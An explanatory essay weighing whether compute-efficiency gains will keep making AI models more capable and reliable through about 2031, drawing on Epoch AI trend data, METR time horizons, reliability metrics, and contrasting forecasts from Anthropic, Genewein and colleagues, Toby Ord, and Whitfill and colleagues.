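# Will gains in compute efficiency keep making AI models smarter and more reliable?

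## What the question asks and how its terms are measured

AI models such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude learn from data through an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips. This computing power, or "compute", is one of the main costs of building them. Developers get more out of each dollar of compute every year, because better chips perform more operations per dollar and better training methods need fewer operations to produce a model of a given ability. Meanwhile, the best models have become far more able, though they still make mistakes that a careful person would not.

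Will those gains in efficiency keep making models smarter and more reliable over the next three to five years, to about 2029 to 2031? That is really three claims:

1. Compute efficiency will keep growing.
2. Its growth will yield markedly more capable models.
3. The more capable models will be reliable enough to work unsupervised.

Any of these can be true while the others are false. Efficiency could keep growing while developers use the gains to sell existing abilities more cheaply, without making models much smarter. Models could get much smarter with no gain in efficiency if investors paid for ever larger training runs. A model could solve increasingly hard problems and still delete the wrong file one time in twenty. And a model that gets no smarter could become more reliable through better checks or narrower tasks. Being sure that chips and methods will keep improving therefore doesn't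 commit someone to any view about how well models will work unsupervised.

### Compute and what a dollar of it buys

Compute is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer. *Training compute* is the total number of FLOP a developer uses to train a model. Training has two broad stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the text in a very large collection. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour, partly through reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. Both stages count towards training compute, although developers publish little about post-training.

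*Inference compute* is what the finished model uses when it answers a question or carries out a task. A developer pays for training compute once and for inference compute every time somebody uses the model. Inference compute also affects how well a model does, because "reasoning" models work through a problem at length before they answer. A better score can therefore come from better training or from more computation on each question.

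Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023) took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and cost about $40 million. For xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025), it estimates 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million. Compute rose about 24-fold between the two models while spending rose only about 12-fold, because each dollar bought almost twice as many operations.

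That leftover factor is *price-performance*, the computing performance that one dollar of chips buys, after inflation. Epoch AI tracks it across the whole market by dividing the total performance of the AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them, in constant 2025 dollars. The performance figures are theoretical peaks from the chips' specification sheets. Real training runs get less than the peak, by an amount that depends on the software and the network connecting the chips.

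*Software efficiency* is the factor by which better algorithms and data cut the training compute needed for a given capability. If a developer needs 10²⁵ FLOP to reach some level of ability this year, and a third of that next year because of cleaner data and a better model design, software efficiency has risen 3x. People often call this algorithmic progress, but an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter *Gradient Updates*, which carries its authors' own views, argues that the name is misleading because much of the gain may come from better data.

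Researchers count this saving as extra compute by using *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in software efficiency since some reference date. If the developer uses 10²⁵ FLOP again next year, with methods three times as efficient, its effective compute is 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, because this year's methods would need three times as many operations to produce an equally good model.

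Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, join the pieces into one chain. Price-performance is a function *f*ₕ that turns an investment of *i* dollars into a number of operations. Software efficiency is a function *f*ₐ that turns operations into performance *p*. So

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)).

Both functions improve over time, and "compute efficiency" is the two combined. A rise in *i* does not count as efficiency, so a developer that trains a better model by spending ten times as much may be no more efficient than before.

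### How fast effective compute grows

Current figures allow a rough calculation. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated on 5 November 2026, puts the growth in training costs at 3.5x a year and the growth in chip performance per dollar at 1.49x a year. Training compute is dollars spent times operations per dollar, so the growth rates multiply:

3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2

This roughly matches the dashboard's separate measurement that the training compute of frontier language models, the most capable ones of their time, grows 5x a year.

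The dashboard has no figure for software efficiency. The *Gradient Updates* essay collects the published estimates, and two of them, by Ho and colleagues in 2024 and by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker in 2025, come out at 3x a year. The essay's own best guess, which tries to include post-training, is 10x. Taking 3x and 10x as the ends of a range, effective compute grows each year by

5 × 3 = 15x at the low end and 5 × 10 = 50x at the high end.

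Most people who quote such numbers have the total in mind. But the total includes the 3.5x from bigger budgets, and the question is about efficiency. With spending held flat, what remains is

1.49 × 3 ≈ 4.5x to 1.49 × 10 ≈ 15x a year.

Even at 4.5x a year, a developer with a fixed budget would have about 90 times as much effective compute after three years.

There are several reasons not to lean on these numbers too hard. The input series cover different periods. The 5x for training compute describes the years since 2020, the 1.49x for chips describes sales from early 2023 to the end of 2025, and the dashboard states no period for the 3.5x. The choice of period matters: Epoch AI's other series on training costs, with models going back to 2016, grows at only 2.4x a year, and 2.4 × 1.49 is about 3.6, well short of 5. The neat agreement above is partly luck in which series one picks. (The efficiency-only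 figure does not use the cost series, so it escapes this particular problem.)

Software efficiency is by far the least certain input. The essay's guess is 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. Replacing the 3x to 10x range with that full interval means growth from efficiency alone could be anywhere from 3x to 75x a year.

Subtracting spending also assumes that software efficiency would keep rising at the same pace if training runs stopped getting bigger. It might not, because some improvements are *scale-dependent innovations*, changes in method whose efficiency gain grows with the training compute used. If much of the measured progress comes from these, then flat budgets would also slow gains in software efficiency, and 4.5x to 15x is too high.

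Effective compute is an input to training, and fifteen times as much of it does not make a model fifteen times as capable. Researchers describe the link with *scaling laws*, fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, data and training compute. How fast effective compute grows is a separate question from how much each further increase improves a model's useful abilities.

### Frontier progress and catch-up progress

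A gain in efficiency can show up as *frontier progress*, which means reaching a capability for the first time, or as *catch-up progress*, which means reaching an existing capability with fewer resources.

Image recognition gives a clear example of catch-up. Pilz and colleagues report that training a model to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The cost fell, but models could already reach that accuracy in 2017. Similarly, if a small company spent $20 million next year to match a model that cost $500 million this year, its customers would benefit and people concerned about misuse might worry, but the cheaper model would not add to what AI can do.

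This happens often with real models. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the best open-weight model on its cybersecurity index in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. (The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters so that others can run it.) GLM-5.3 matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI put the lag at a year or less even for open models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card.

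According to Pilz and colleagues, the same improvement drives both kinds of progress. It makes existing abilities cheaper for everyone, and it lets the biggest spenders train better models on the same budget. If this were always true, the distinction would matter less, because fast catch-up would indicate that the frontier was also moving fast.

But some techniques help only with catching up. The clearest example is *distillation*, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. This can cut training compute steeply, but someone must first train the larger model. If no one has trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation lets others match the best existing model with less compute, but not surpass it. *Gradient Updates* concedes that the usual definition of effective compute works less well here.

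*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) concludes that technical progress has its largest effects below the frontier. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, but that much of the progress in top scores required models that cost more to run.

A common way to estimate gains in software efficiency is to fix a capability level and track how the training compute needed to reach it falls as newer models come out. Because this method measures how efficiently newer models catch up to a level already reached, using its rate to forecast the frontier could overstate progress.

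### How researchers measure capability

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Single benchmarks are poor measures of long-run progress because models' scores rise from near zero to near 100% within a few years, after which the test no longer distinguishes between models. Two measures are designed to avoid this problem.

The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score per model. The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out, resembles the one that school examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has a capability *C*. Each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope α, which describes how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. The expected score is

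1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4 on the index. As a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, which has a gentle slope, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a steeper one. A large jump on one benchmark may therefore reflect a modest change in underlying capability.

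The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and there is no maximum. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166. Only differences between scores are meaningful, and anyone who has used both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 has some sense of how large a 20-point difference is. The index also has the faults of the benchmarks it includes, so if a developer tunes its model to the tests, the score will overstate the model's ability.

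The other measure, the *time horizon*, is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a paper by researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, introduced it. METR times paid professionals on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent, which is a model that uses tools and acts over many steps. The agent usually succeeds at tasks that take people a few minutes and fails more often as the tasks get longer, so METR fits a falling curve of success rate against human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% time horizon, where it crosses 80%, is always shorter.

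METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works alone for two hours. It also does not mean that the agent can do every kind of work that takes a person two hours. The figures are rough. A 2026 METR note by one of the method's main developers gives the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 as about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. The note adds that the 80% horizon is not a fully independent measurement, because the same two-parameter curve produces both horizons. As a result, an agent that gets better at very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon.

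### Two systems that both score 90%

*Accuracy* is the share of tasks a model gets right. *Reliability* is how consistently, robustly, predictably and safely a system performs. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) drew these four criteria from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They point out that two agents can have the same accuracy even if one fails predictably on specific tasks and the other fails at random.

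Suppose a company tests two agents on 1,000 refund requests, a tenth of them in foreign currencies, and both score 90%. Agent A gets every dollar request right and every foreign-currency request wrong. Agent B has a 90% chance of getting any request right, so it may handle the same request correctly once and incorrectly the next time.

The company can use Agent A right away by sending the foreign-currency requests to its staff and letting the agent handle the other 900 unchecked. Agent B also makes about 100 mistakes, but the company can't tell which requests it will get wrong, so the staff must either check all 1,000 or accept the errors. Agent A makes no mistakes on ten consecutive requests in dollars, while Agent B completes ten requests without a mistake only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

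Rabanser and colleagues measure part of this difference with a formula. If *p* is the share of repeated attempts at a task that succeed, outcome consistency is (2*p* − 1)², averaged over tasks. Agent A always succeeds or always fails at a given request, so it scores 1. Agent B has *p* = 0.9 on every task, so it scores 0.64. An agent that failed at everything would also score 1, so consistency isn't good by itself. It helps with Agent A because the company knows which requests not to give it.

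Repetition can improve Agent B's accuracy but not Agent A's. If Agent B's errors are independent, the company can run it three times on each request and take the majority answer, which raises accuracy to about 97% but uses three times the inference compute.

Real agents fall between the two. METR found that, among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

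How reliable a model needs to be depends on the job. Engineers often count reliability in *nines*, where 90% success is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three, so each further nine means a tenth as many failures. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* sets its standard by whether a person reviews the output. Moderate reliability may be enough when someone does, as with a coding assistant, but the tracker calls 90% success with unpredictable failures unacceptable when no one does. METR says in its note that some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more before they are worth automating. It adds that nobody can yet fit a time horizon at 99% success, because that would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with faults in far fewer than one task in a hundred. The published horizons stop at 80% success.

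## The view that models will keep getting smarter and reliability will follow

The inputs to AI have grown fast for about a decade, and models have improved with them. The people most confident about all three claims see no reason for either trend to stop in the next few years, and they expect better models to make fewer mistakes.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, makes the case from the record of the company's own Claude models. Genewein (2026), in *What comes after AGI?*, starts from computing power instead. Tim Genewein is a research scientist at Google DeepMind, and AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, turned similar trends into *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario that it published in April 2025. The shared argument goes roughly like this:

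1. The inputs to AI have compounded for about a decade.
2. Capability has risen along with them.
3. Nothing in the record so far shows the rise ending.
4. As models manage longer tasks, they fail less often at tasks of any given length.

The first three premises support the claim that models will get smarter. Reliability depends on the fourth.

### Ten times more effective compute each year

The arithmetic behind Genewein's essay comes from a longer technical report. There Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, multiply three growth rates from the past decade. Chips have delivered about 1.5x more operations per dollar each year, investment in hardware has grown 2.5x, and algorithms have needed about three times less compute for the same result:

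1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round this down to 10x a year and call it conservative. It is lower than the earlier estimate of 15x to 50x, partly because compute grows only 3.75x a year (1.5 × 2.5) in their calculation, compared with 5x in the earlier one. If 10x a year continues to the end of the decade, effective compute will be about 1,000 times what it is today.

Genewein and colleagues argue that even if investors lost patience and investment stopped growing, better chips and algorithms would still cut the cost of a fixed piece of AI work by at least 4x a year. This is probably the strongest part of their case. At that rate, a job that needs $1 billion of compute today would need about $1 million in five years and just under $1,000 in ten. Their examples of such work include moving a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and finding and drafting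 patches for nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux kernel. Today only organisations with very large budgets can run jobs at the top of this range.

This is catch-up progress, though, and it would happen even if no model ever got smarter than the current best. Genewein and colleagues argue that cheap compute also leads to frontier progress by letting developers train larger models, spend more inference compute on each question, and run many agents together on one problem. They don't claim to know how much more capable this makes models. If effective compute grows 10x a year, capability could rise by one step a year, assuming each equal step needs ten times more effective compute than the last, or tenfold a year, assuming capability is proportional to effective compute. They allow for either rate or anything in between. According to *Что будет после AGI*, a Russian summary of their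 essay, they also concede that scaling alone does not guarantee every intellectual ability that superintelligence would need.

Epoch AI writes that the trends in training compute, cost and data-centre size appear set to continue through 2030. In its data, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about 6x a year in 2023, during the rush that followed ChatGPT, but has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. Capability kept rising through that slowdown, and at a faster rate.

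### The capability record

The Epoch Capabilities Index covers the longest period. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, OpenAI's o1 about 142 in December 2024, and GPT-6 Astra 166 in September 2026. The frontier rose about 16 points in the first 21 months and about 24 in the next 21.

Progress sped up when OpenAI released the first reasoning model in September 2024. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has since advanced by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. A gain of 14 points is about 70% of the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

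Models have quickly approached the maximum score on several benchmarks. On SWE-bench, where a model must fix a reported bug in a real codebase and pass the project's tests, Anthropic reports that scores rose from low single digits to near the maximum in two years. On CORE-Bench, where a model must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, success rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to saturation fifteen months later. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, rose from around 5% at its launch in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, on a version from which Epoch AI had removed faulty problems.

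Supporters of this view rely most on METR's time horizons, because these have no maximum score. Anthropic cites three of its models as examples. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. A year later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete tasks of about an hour and a half, and a year after that, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks. Anthropic estimates that the length of tasks models can complete now doubles roughly every four months, where it used to double every seven.

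How fast the horizon doubles depends on which models one includes. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR's fit to models since 2024 gave a doubling time of 89 days, while its fit to models since 2019 gave a bit over six months. The AI Futures Project settled on 4 to 4.5 months in April 2026. METR later corrected its method, which cut recent horizon estimates by up to 20%. This is a small change, since a 20% cut is only about a third of a doubling.

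Anthropic also writes that improvement is accelerating. Improvement has been faster since 2024 than in the years before, but there is no good evidence of further acceleration since then. Anthropic's three examples don't show acceleration on their own. Going from four minutes to ninety in a year means doubling every 2.7 months, and going from ninety minutes to twelve hours means doubling every four months, so the second year looks slower. Most of that difference is probably noise. METR's January table gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet 60 minutes rather than 90, which makes the doubling time a little over three months in both years.

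METR also found that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and it calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Its data therefore show no break up to about the spring of 2026, but can't show a break or rule one out after that. For the later period, evidence that the trend has continued has to come from the ECI and individual feats.

Some of those feats are hard to assess. In November 2026, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, believed he had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, while working with Claude. A correct proof would be stronger evidence than any benchmark score, but nobody had verified the claim, so for now it adds little evidence.

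### From longer tasks to fewer mistakes

The argument so far concerns what models can do at their best, or in half of their attempts. The fourth premise uses METR's curve, which plots success rate against task length. If the whole curve shifts towards longer tasks as models improve, their success rate on a task of fixed length must rise.

Suppose, for illustration, that the curve keeps its shape, so that an agent always succeeds 80% of the time on tasks one-fifth as long as those it completes half the time. An agent with a one-hour horizon then succeeds at half of one-hour tasks. With a five-hour horizon it succeeds at 80% of them, with a 12-hour horizon at about 90%, and with a 96-hour horizon at about 98%. Going from 12 hours to 96 takes three doublings, or one year at Anthropic's rate. In that year the agent's failures on one-hour tasks would fall by a factor of five or six, even if no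 one worked specifically on reliability.

It would be very good if reliability improved as models got smarter, and people who expect this tend not to treat reliability as a separate problem. On this reasoning, an agent that fails at a day's work today should already be dependable at an hour's work, and should be dependable at a day's work fairly soon, so the user just has to wait or give it shorter tasks.

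But this conclusion assumes that the curve will keep its shape. Anthropic supports that assumption with a footnote, where it says that the trend looks the same at 80% reliability as at 50%. The company also reports that Claude's success rate on its staff's most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%, as judged by another copy of Claude. Both 80% and 76% are well below the 98% or 99% at which a company might stop checking the work.

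Anthropic describes the time horizon as the length of task that models can "reliably complete on their own", but a footnote explains that this means completing it half the time. Few people would call that success rate reliable, and a reader who skips the footnote will think that Claude Opus 4.6 can be trusted with a 12-hour job.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In late 2024, news reports claimed that AI had hit a "scaling wall". Developers were training larger models on more text but reportedly getting smaller improvements than they had hoped. Chatbots did seem to be improving slowly at the time. Then reasoning models arrived, and within about a year the best models were improving faster than before.

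People who expect continued progress often cite this episode. The predicted wall was wrong as a forecast about AI in general, but it describes the older, non-reasoning approach better. Non-reasoning models have improved by 6 points a year, less than half the pace of the frontier, though this may understate what the approach could have done, because developers have since put much of their effort into reasoning models. The overall trend continued because a new way of using compute arrived just as the old one appeared to be weakening.

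How reassuring that is depends on whether such rescues are routine. Genewein and colleagues write that efficiency gains have come largely from many small changes that add up, with only a few breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer, the design that underlies current language models. Anthropic similarly says that big ideas in AI come years apart, and that in between people scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. If that's right, we should expect a smooth trend that continues as long as enough people keep working on it. A less reassuring reading is that the past three years included one large, well-timed discovery, and that nobody can plan when the next will come.

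Experts have tended to underestimate how quickly AI would improve, at least on benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. This supports premise 2 for benchmarks, but it doesn't show that experts were also too cautious about AI's effects outside benchmarks, where they may have had better reasons for caution.

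*AI 2027* erred in the opposite direction. In its scenario, AI systems take over most AI research during 2027 and become far more capable than people by the end of that year. Actual progress has been slower. The AI Futures Project got the direction of progress right when many people thought the idea absurd, but it got the speed wrong. That is a serious fault in an argument about the next three to five years, because such an argument is mostly about speed.

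Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has changed his forecast less. In January 2025 he thought AGI was probably three to five years away, or 2028 to 2030. By June 2026 his estimate was 2030, give or take a year. A slip of about a year over seventeen months is a mildly bad sign, but nobody can yet say whether the forecast is right.

### What they expect by 2030

Anthropic forecasts that, if the trend holds, models could do tasks in 2026 that take a skilled person days, and tasks in 2027 that take weeks. To show how much this depends on the choice of trend, the results below start from Claude Opus 4.6, at 12 hours in February 2026, and apply each of the doubling times. They are in working time, with 40-hour weeks and 2,000-hour years.

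| Doubling time | 50% horizon at end of 2027 | 50% horizon at end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2.6 weeks | 7 months |
| 4 months | 14 weeks | 17 years |
| 89 days | 1.1 years | about 330 years |

Even the slow trend reaches tasks of more than two weeks by the end of 2027. Anthropic's forecast therefore doesn't depend on the recent acceleration lasting, as long as progress doesn't fall well below its older pace. The column for 2029 runs from seven months to three centuries, so these trends give almost no guidance about the end of the decade. It's also unclear what a 330-year horizon would mean, since nobody can time a person on such a task.

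Anthropic acknowledges that it might be wrong and that its exponential curves may turn out to be S-curves, which rise steeply and then flatten. More compute and data might not produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one, and progress would then have to wait for a new idea. A shortage of chips or electricity, or some outside shock, could also delay progress. The company thinks a stall is unlikely because every capability it can measure has followed the same curve, and it writes, "We have not yet seen that curve bend." It thinks it more likely that AI will do a growing share of AI research while people set the direction.

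The lack of a slowdown so far is weaker evidence for continued progress than Anthropic makes it sound. An S-curve looks like an exponential until shortly before it bends, so the data so far fit both. The record is evidence against the bend having already happened. It is also some evidence against a bend in the next year or so, because a trend that has lasted several years is unlikely to end in any particular one. That reasoning gets weaker with each year added to the forecast.

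Genewein and colleagues are more guarded. They write that the pace of the past decade might continue without major obstacles until at least 2030. For instance, developers might get around a shortage of good data by training models on the models' own attempts at tasks. But they say the current approach may equally reach its natural limits by the end of the decade.

The newsletter post *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence* quotes Hassabis as saying that AGI needs one or two more big breakthroughs, probably in areas such as continual learning, remembering what matters, and long-term planning. His date for AGI is close to those of people who simply extrapolate current trends, but he is counting on discoveries that nobody has made yet, so his date doesn't support the view that efficiency gains alone will be enough.

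### The two assumptions underneath

The argument depends first on continued growth in the inputs, and the largest input by far is money. If the cost of the largest training run keeps growing 3.5x a year from Epoch AI's estimate of $500 million for Grok 4 in 2025, one run in 2029 will cost about $75 billion. At the 2.5x a year that Genewein and colleagues use for hardware investment, it would cost about $20 billion. Someone may pay that, but the record of capability gains comes entirely from years in which spending rose steeply, so it doesn't show how fast models would improve through efficiency alone.

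The argument also assumes that benchmarks measure what people care about. METR's tasks come mostly from software and related fields, where a program can check the answer and a model can practise the same kind of task millions of times during training. Models may improve more slowly at work without those features. Benchmarks can also be faulty. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that SWE-bench Verified, the most widely used version of SWE-bench, was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. Its audit had found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and that many of the problems models kept failing had tests that rejected correct solutions. Anthropic cites the saturation of that benchmark among its evidence of progress. Models have certainly become much better at programming since 2024, but a score near 100% on that test is a poor measure of how much they have improved.

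## The view that progress will slow because compute growth will slow

In each year of AI's recent rise, developers used several times more compute than the year before. Some people conclude that progress will slow when that growth does. They mostly accept that models have improved quickly and that training methods keep getting better, but they doubt that developers can keep increasing compute at that rate.

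Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University who works on risks to humanity's future, has argued for this view in general terms in a series of essays and interviews. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turned a similar idea into a mathematical model that gives dates for the slowdown.

### Steady gains from exponentially growing inputs

Ord starts from the scaling laws that led AI companies to build bigger models. OpenAI researchers found in 2020 that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as training compute rises. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), Ord points out that the error falls slowly. It is proportional to compute to the power of −0.05, so each halving of the error takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much compute.

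Better training methods don't change the shape of this curve. If they cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, the figure Ord uses, they reduce the error by only about 5% a year (3^−0.05 ≈ 0.95).

But a small fall in prediction error can come with a large gain in ability, as Ord accepts. Training compute rose about 5,000-fold between GPT-2 and GPT-4, in two steps of roughly 70 times each. By the formula, this increase should have cut the error by only about a third, yet the models became obviously much more capable at each step. The slow fall in error is therefore a weak reason to expect disappointing models.

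Cost is a better reason to expect compute growth to slow. Companies could afford two 70-fold increases because they started from small research projects. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost $500 million. At unchanged chip prices, another 70-fold increase from there would cost $35 billion, and the one after that about $2.5 trillion. If chips keep improving at 1.49x a year, five years of improvement would cut the $2.5 trillion to about $330 billion, still nearly 700 times what Grok 4 cost.

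Developers can put extra compute into pre-training, RL or inference. Ord thinks pre-training is already becoming less effective as a practical way to get better models, whether or not the scaling laws continue to hold. His main example is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained with about ten times as much compute as GPT-4. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025 that OpenAI released the model quietly and announced about a month later that it would retire it. This is some evidence for his view, but it shows how OpenAI treated the model more than how good the model was. Ord concedes that performance is hard to measure and that some people found GPT-4.5 impressive.

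RL and inference then became the main sources of improvement, and Ord expects both to run into the same problem because their gains also require exponentially more compute. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (February 2026), an online discussion of his essays, he estimated that the boost to AI progress from adding compute will fall by about half. He expected a little slowing in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He expected the larger effect later because developers could still scale up RL about tenfold before it used as much compute as pre-training, and perhaps tenfold again after that.

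He concedes that another new way of using compute may keep progress from slowing, as reasoning models did, but he doesn't think people should count on it.

This is a reasonable argument for an eventual slowdown, but we can't predict when exponential growth will stop just from knowing that it can't continue forever. The forecast for 2027 can't be checked yet. The mild slowing he expected in 2026 hasn't shown up in the Epoch Capabilities Index, where the frontier rose from 150 in August 2025 to 166 in September 2026, slightly faster than its recent trend of 14 points a year.

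Ord is also very uncertain about when very powerful AI will arrive. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), a podcast episode recorded in July, he gave 2038 as his median date for AI that could at least double the pace of science and could take over the world. His 80% interval ran from about three years away to more than a hundred. Someone can share his view and still think it might arrive before 2030.

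If budgets stopped growing, progress would slow noticeably but continue at more than half its current pace, assuming capability rises by a fixed amount each time effective compute multiplies by ten. Effective compute now grows 15x to 50x a year. With efficiency gains alone, it would grow 4.5x to 15x a year, which is 55% to 70% of the current pace on a logarithmic scale.

### A model of time horizons and compute

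That calculation assumes that better training methods would keep arriving at the same pace without more compute. Whitfill and colleagues assume they wouldn't. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, which use compute, so slower compute growth slows progress both directly and by slowing the search for better methods.

Their model has two equations. *Y* is METR's 50% time horizon, *C* is the compute used for training, *E* is the compute used for experiments, and *A* is the gain in software efficiency, so *AC* is effective compute. The time horizon depends only on effective compute:

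*Y* = *F*(*AC*)

Here *F* can be any smooth function. Software efficiency follows a standard model of how research produces ideas, which comes from the economist Charles Jones:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

The left side is how fast methods improve. A larger λ means extra experiments help more. A larger β means the difficulty of finding ideas rises faster, so researchers need more experiments to maintain the same percentage improvement.

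The main result takes four steps. "Growth" in these steps means the logarithmic growth rate, so if something grows 5x a year, halving its growth slows it to √5x, or about 2.2x, a year.

1. Since *F* depends only on the product *AC*, a 1% gain in software efficiency lengthens the horizon by as much as 1% more training compute does. If that amount is γ percent, then growth of *Y* = γ × (growth of *C* + growth of *A*).
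2. Dividing Jones's equation by *A* makes the growth of *A* proportional to *E*^λ / *A*^β. When experiments grow quickly, this ratio rises and methods improve faster, which pulls the ratio back down. It settles at a constant level, where growth of *A* = (λ/β) × growth of *E*. Compute is growing so fast that most of this adjustment takes only months.
3. If companies keep dividing compute between training and experiments in the same proportion, both grow as fast as total research and development (R&D) compute. Then growth of *Y* = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute.
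4. Between 2019 and 2025, time horizons and compute each grew at a roughly constant rate. If λ/β is fixed, γ must have been constant too.

If γ stays constant in future, halving the growth of compute will halve the growth of time horizons.

Much of this conclusion comes from the assumption that compute growth causes algorithmic progress. That assumption is built into Jones's equation, in which compute is the only input. Suppose better methods had instead arrived at a steady pace for some other reason, such as companies hiring more researchers. Time horizons and compute would still both have grown steadily, so the historical data would look the same, but a slowdown in compute growth would then slow progress less.

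Whitfill and colleagues tested the claim that γ is constant. If it is, a plot of time horizon against training compute, with both axes logarithmic, should be a straight line for models built with the same methods. They used two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in size but were trained with nearly the same methods. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, somewhat less carefully than METR usually does, and otherwise estimated horizons from benchmark scores.

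This gave 30 data points. The fit used one slope for all of them but gave each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level. Its R² was 0.906, so compute explained about 91% of the variation left after allowing for those levels. The largest models fell somewhat below the line, possibly because Meta trained every Llama 3.1 model on the same text, so the larger ones had less text per parameter. That ratio has probably stayed closer to constant among the models METR tracks. Replacing each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have reached the same prediction error raised R² to 0.949.

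The slope was about 0.45, so ten times more training compute with unchanged methods makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. The straight line fits the data fairly well over four orders of magnitude of compute, but the data come from only two model families, and a curve that flattens towards the top fits slightly better, with an R² of 0.972. Whitfill and colleagues consider the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive, which seems right.

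### The projected delays

Predicting when AI will progress requires a forecast of compute. There are practical reasons to expect compute growth to slow. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and seeing what it earns. Buying more chips takes months, but building power plants and chip factories takes years, and investors will want to see some returns before paying for the next step.

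Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projection of its compute spending up to 2030, which the technology news site The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that chips would keep improving at their past rate and that after 2030 compute would keep growing at the pace projected for 2029 to 2030. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's compute stays close to its historical trend until about 2028, and then its growth slows.

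In the resulting forecast, AI agents reach a one-month time horizon at 50% success in 2033, rather than in 2029 as they would if the trend simply continued. At 80% success, the delay is seven years.

The delay is longer at 80% because an agent's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon, so it takes longer to grow to one month and more of that growth happens after compute growth has slowed. Suppose the 50% horizon is four doublings short of a month and the 80% horizon, which is a fifth as long, is 6.3 doublings short. Each doubling takes seven months at first, but after three doublings compute growth slows and each one takes fourteen. That leaves one slow doubling for the 50% horizon, which delays it by seven months, and 3.3 for the 80% horizon, which delays it by 23 months.

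A slowdown in compute growth delays distant milestones more than near ones, and high reliability on long tasks is further away than moderate reliability. The slowdown would delay a 98% or 99% horizon even more. This explanation doesn't assume that reliability is especially hard to achieve.

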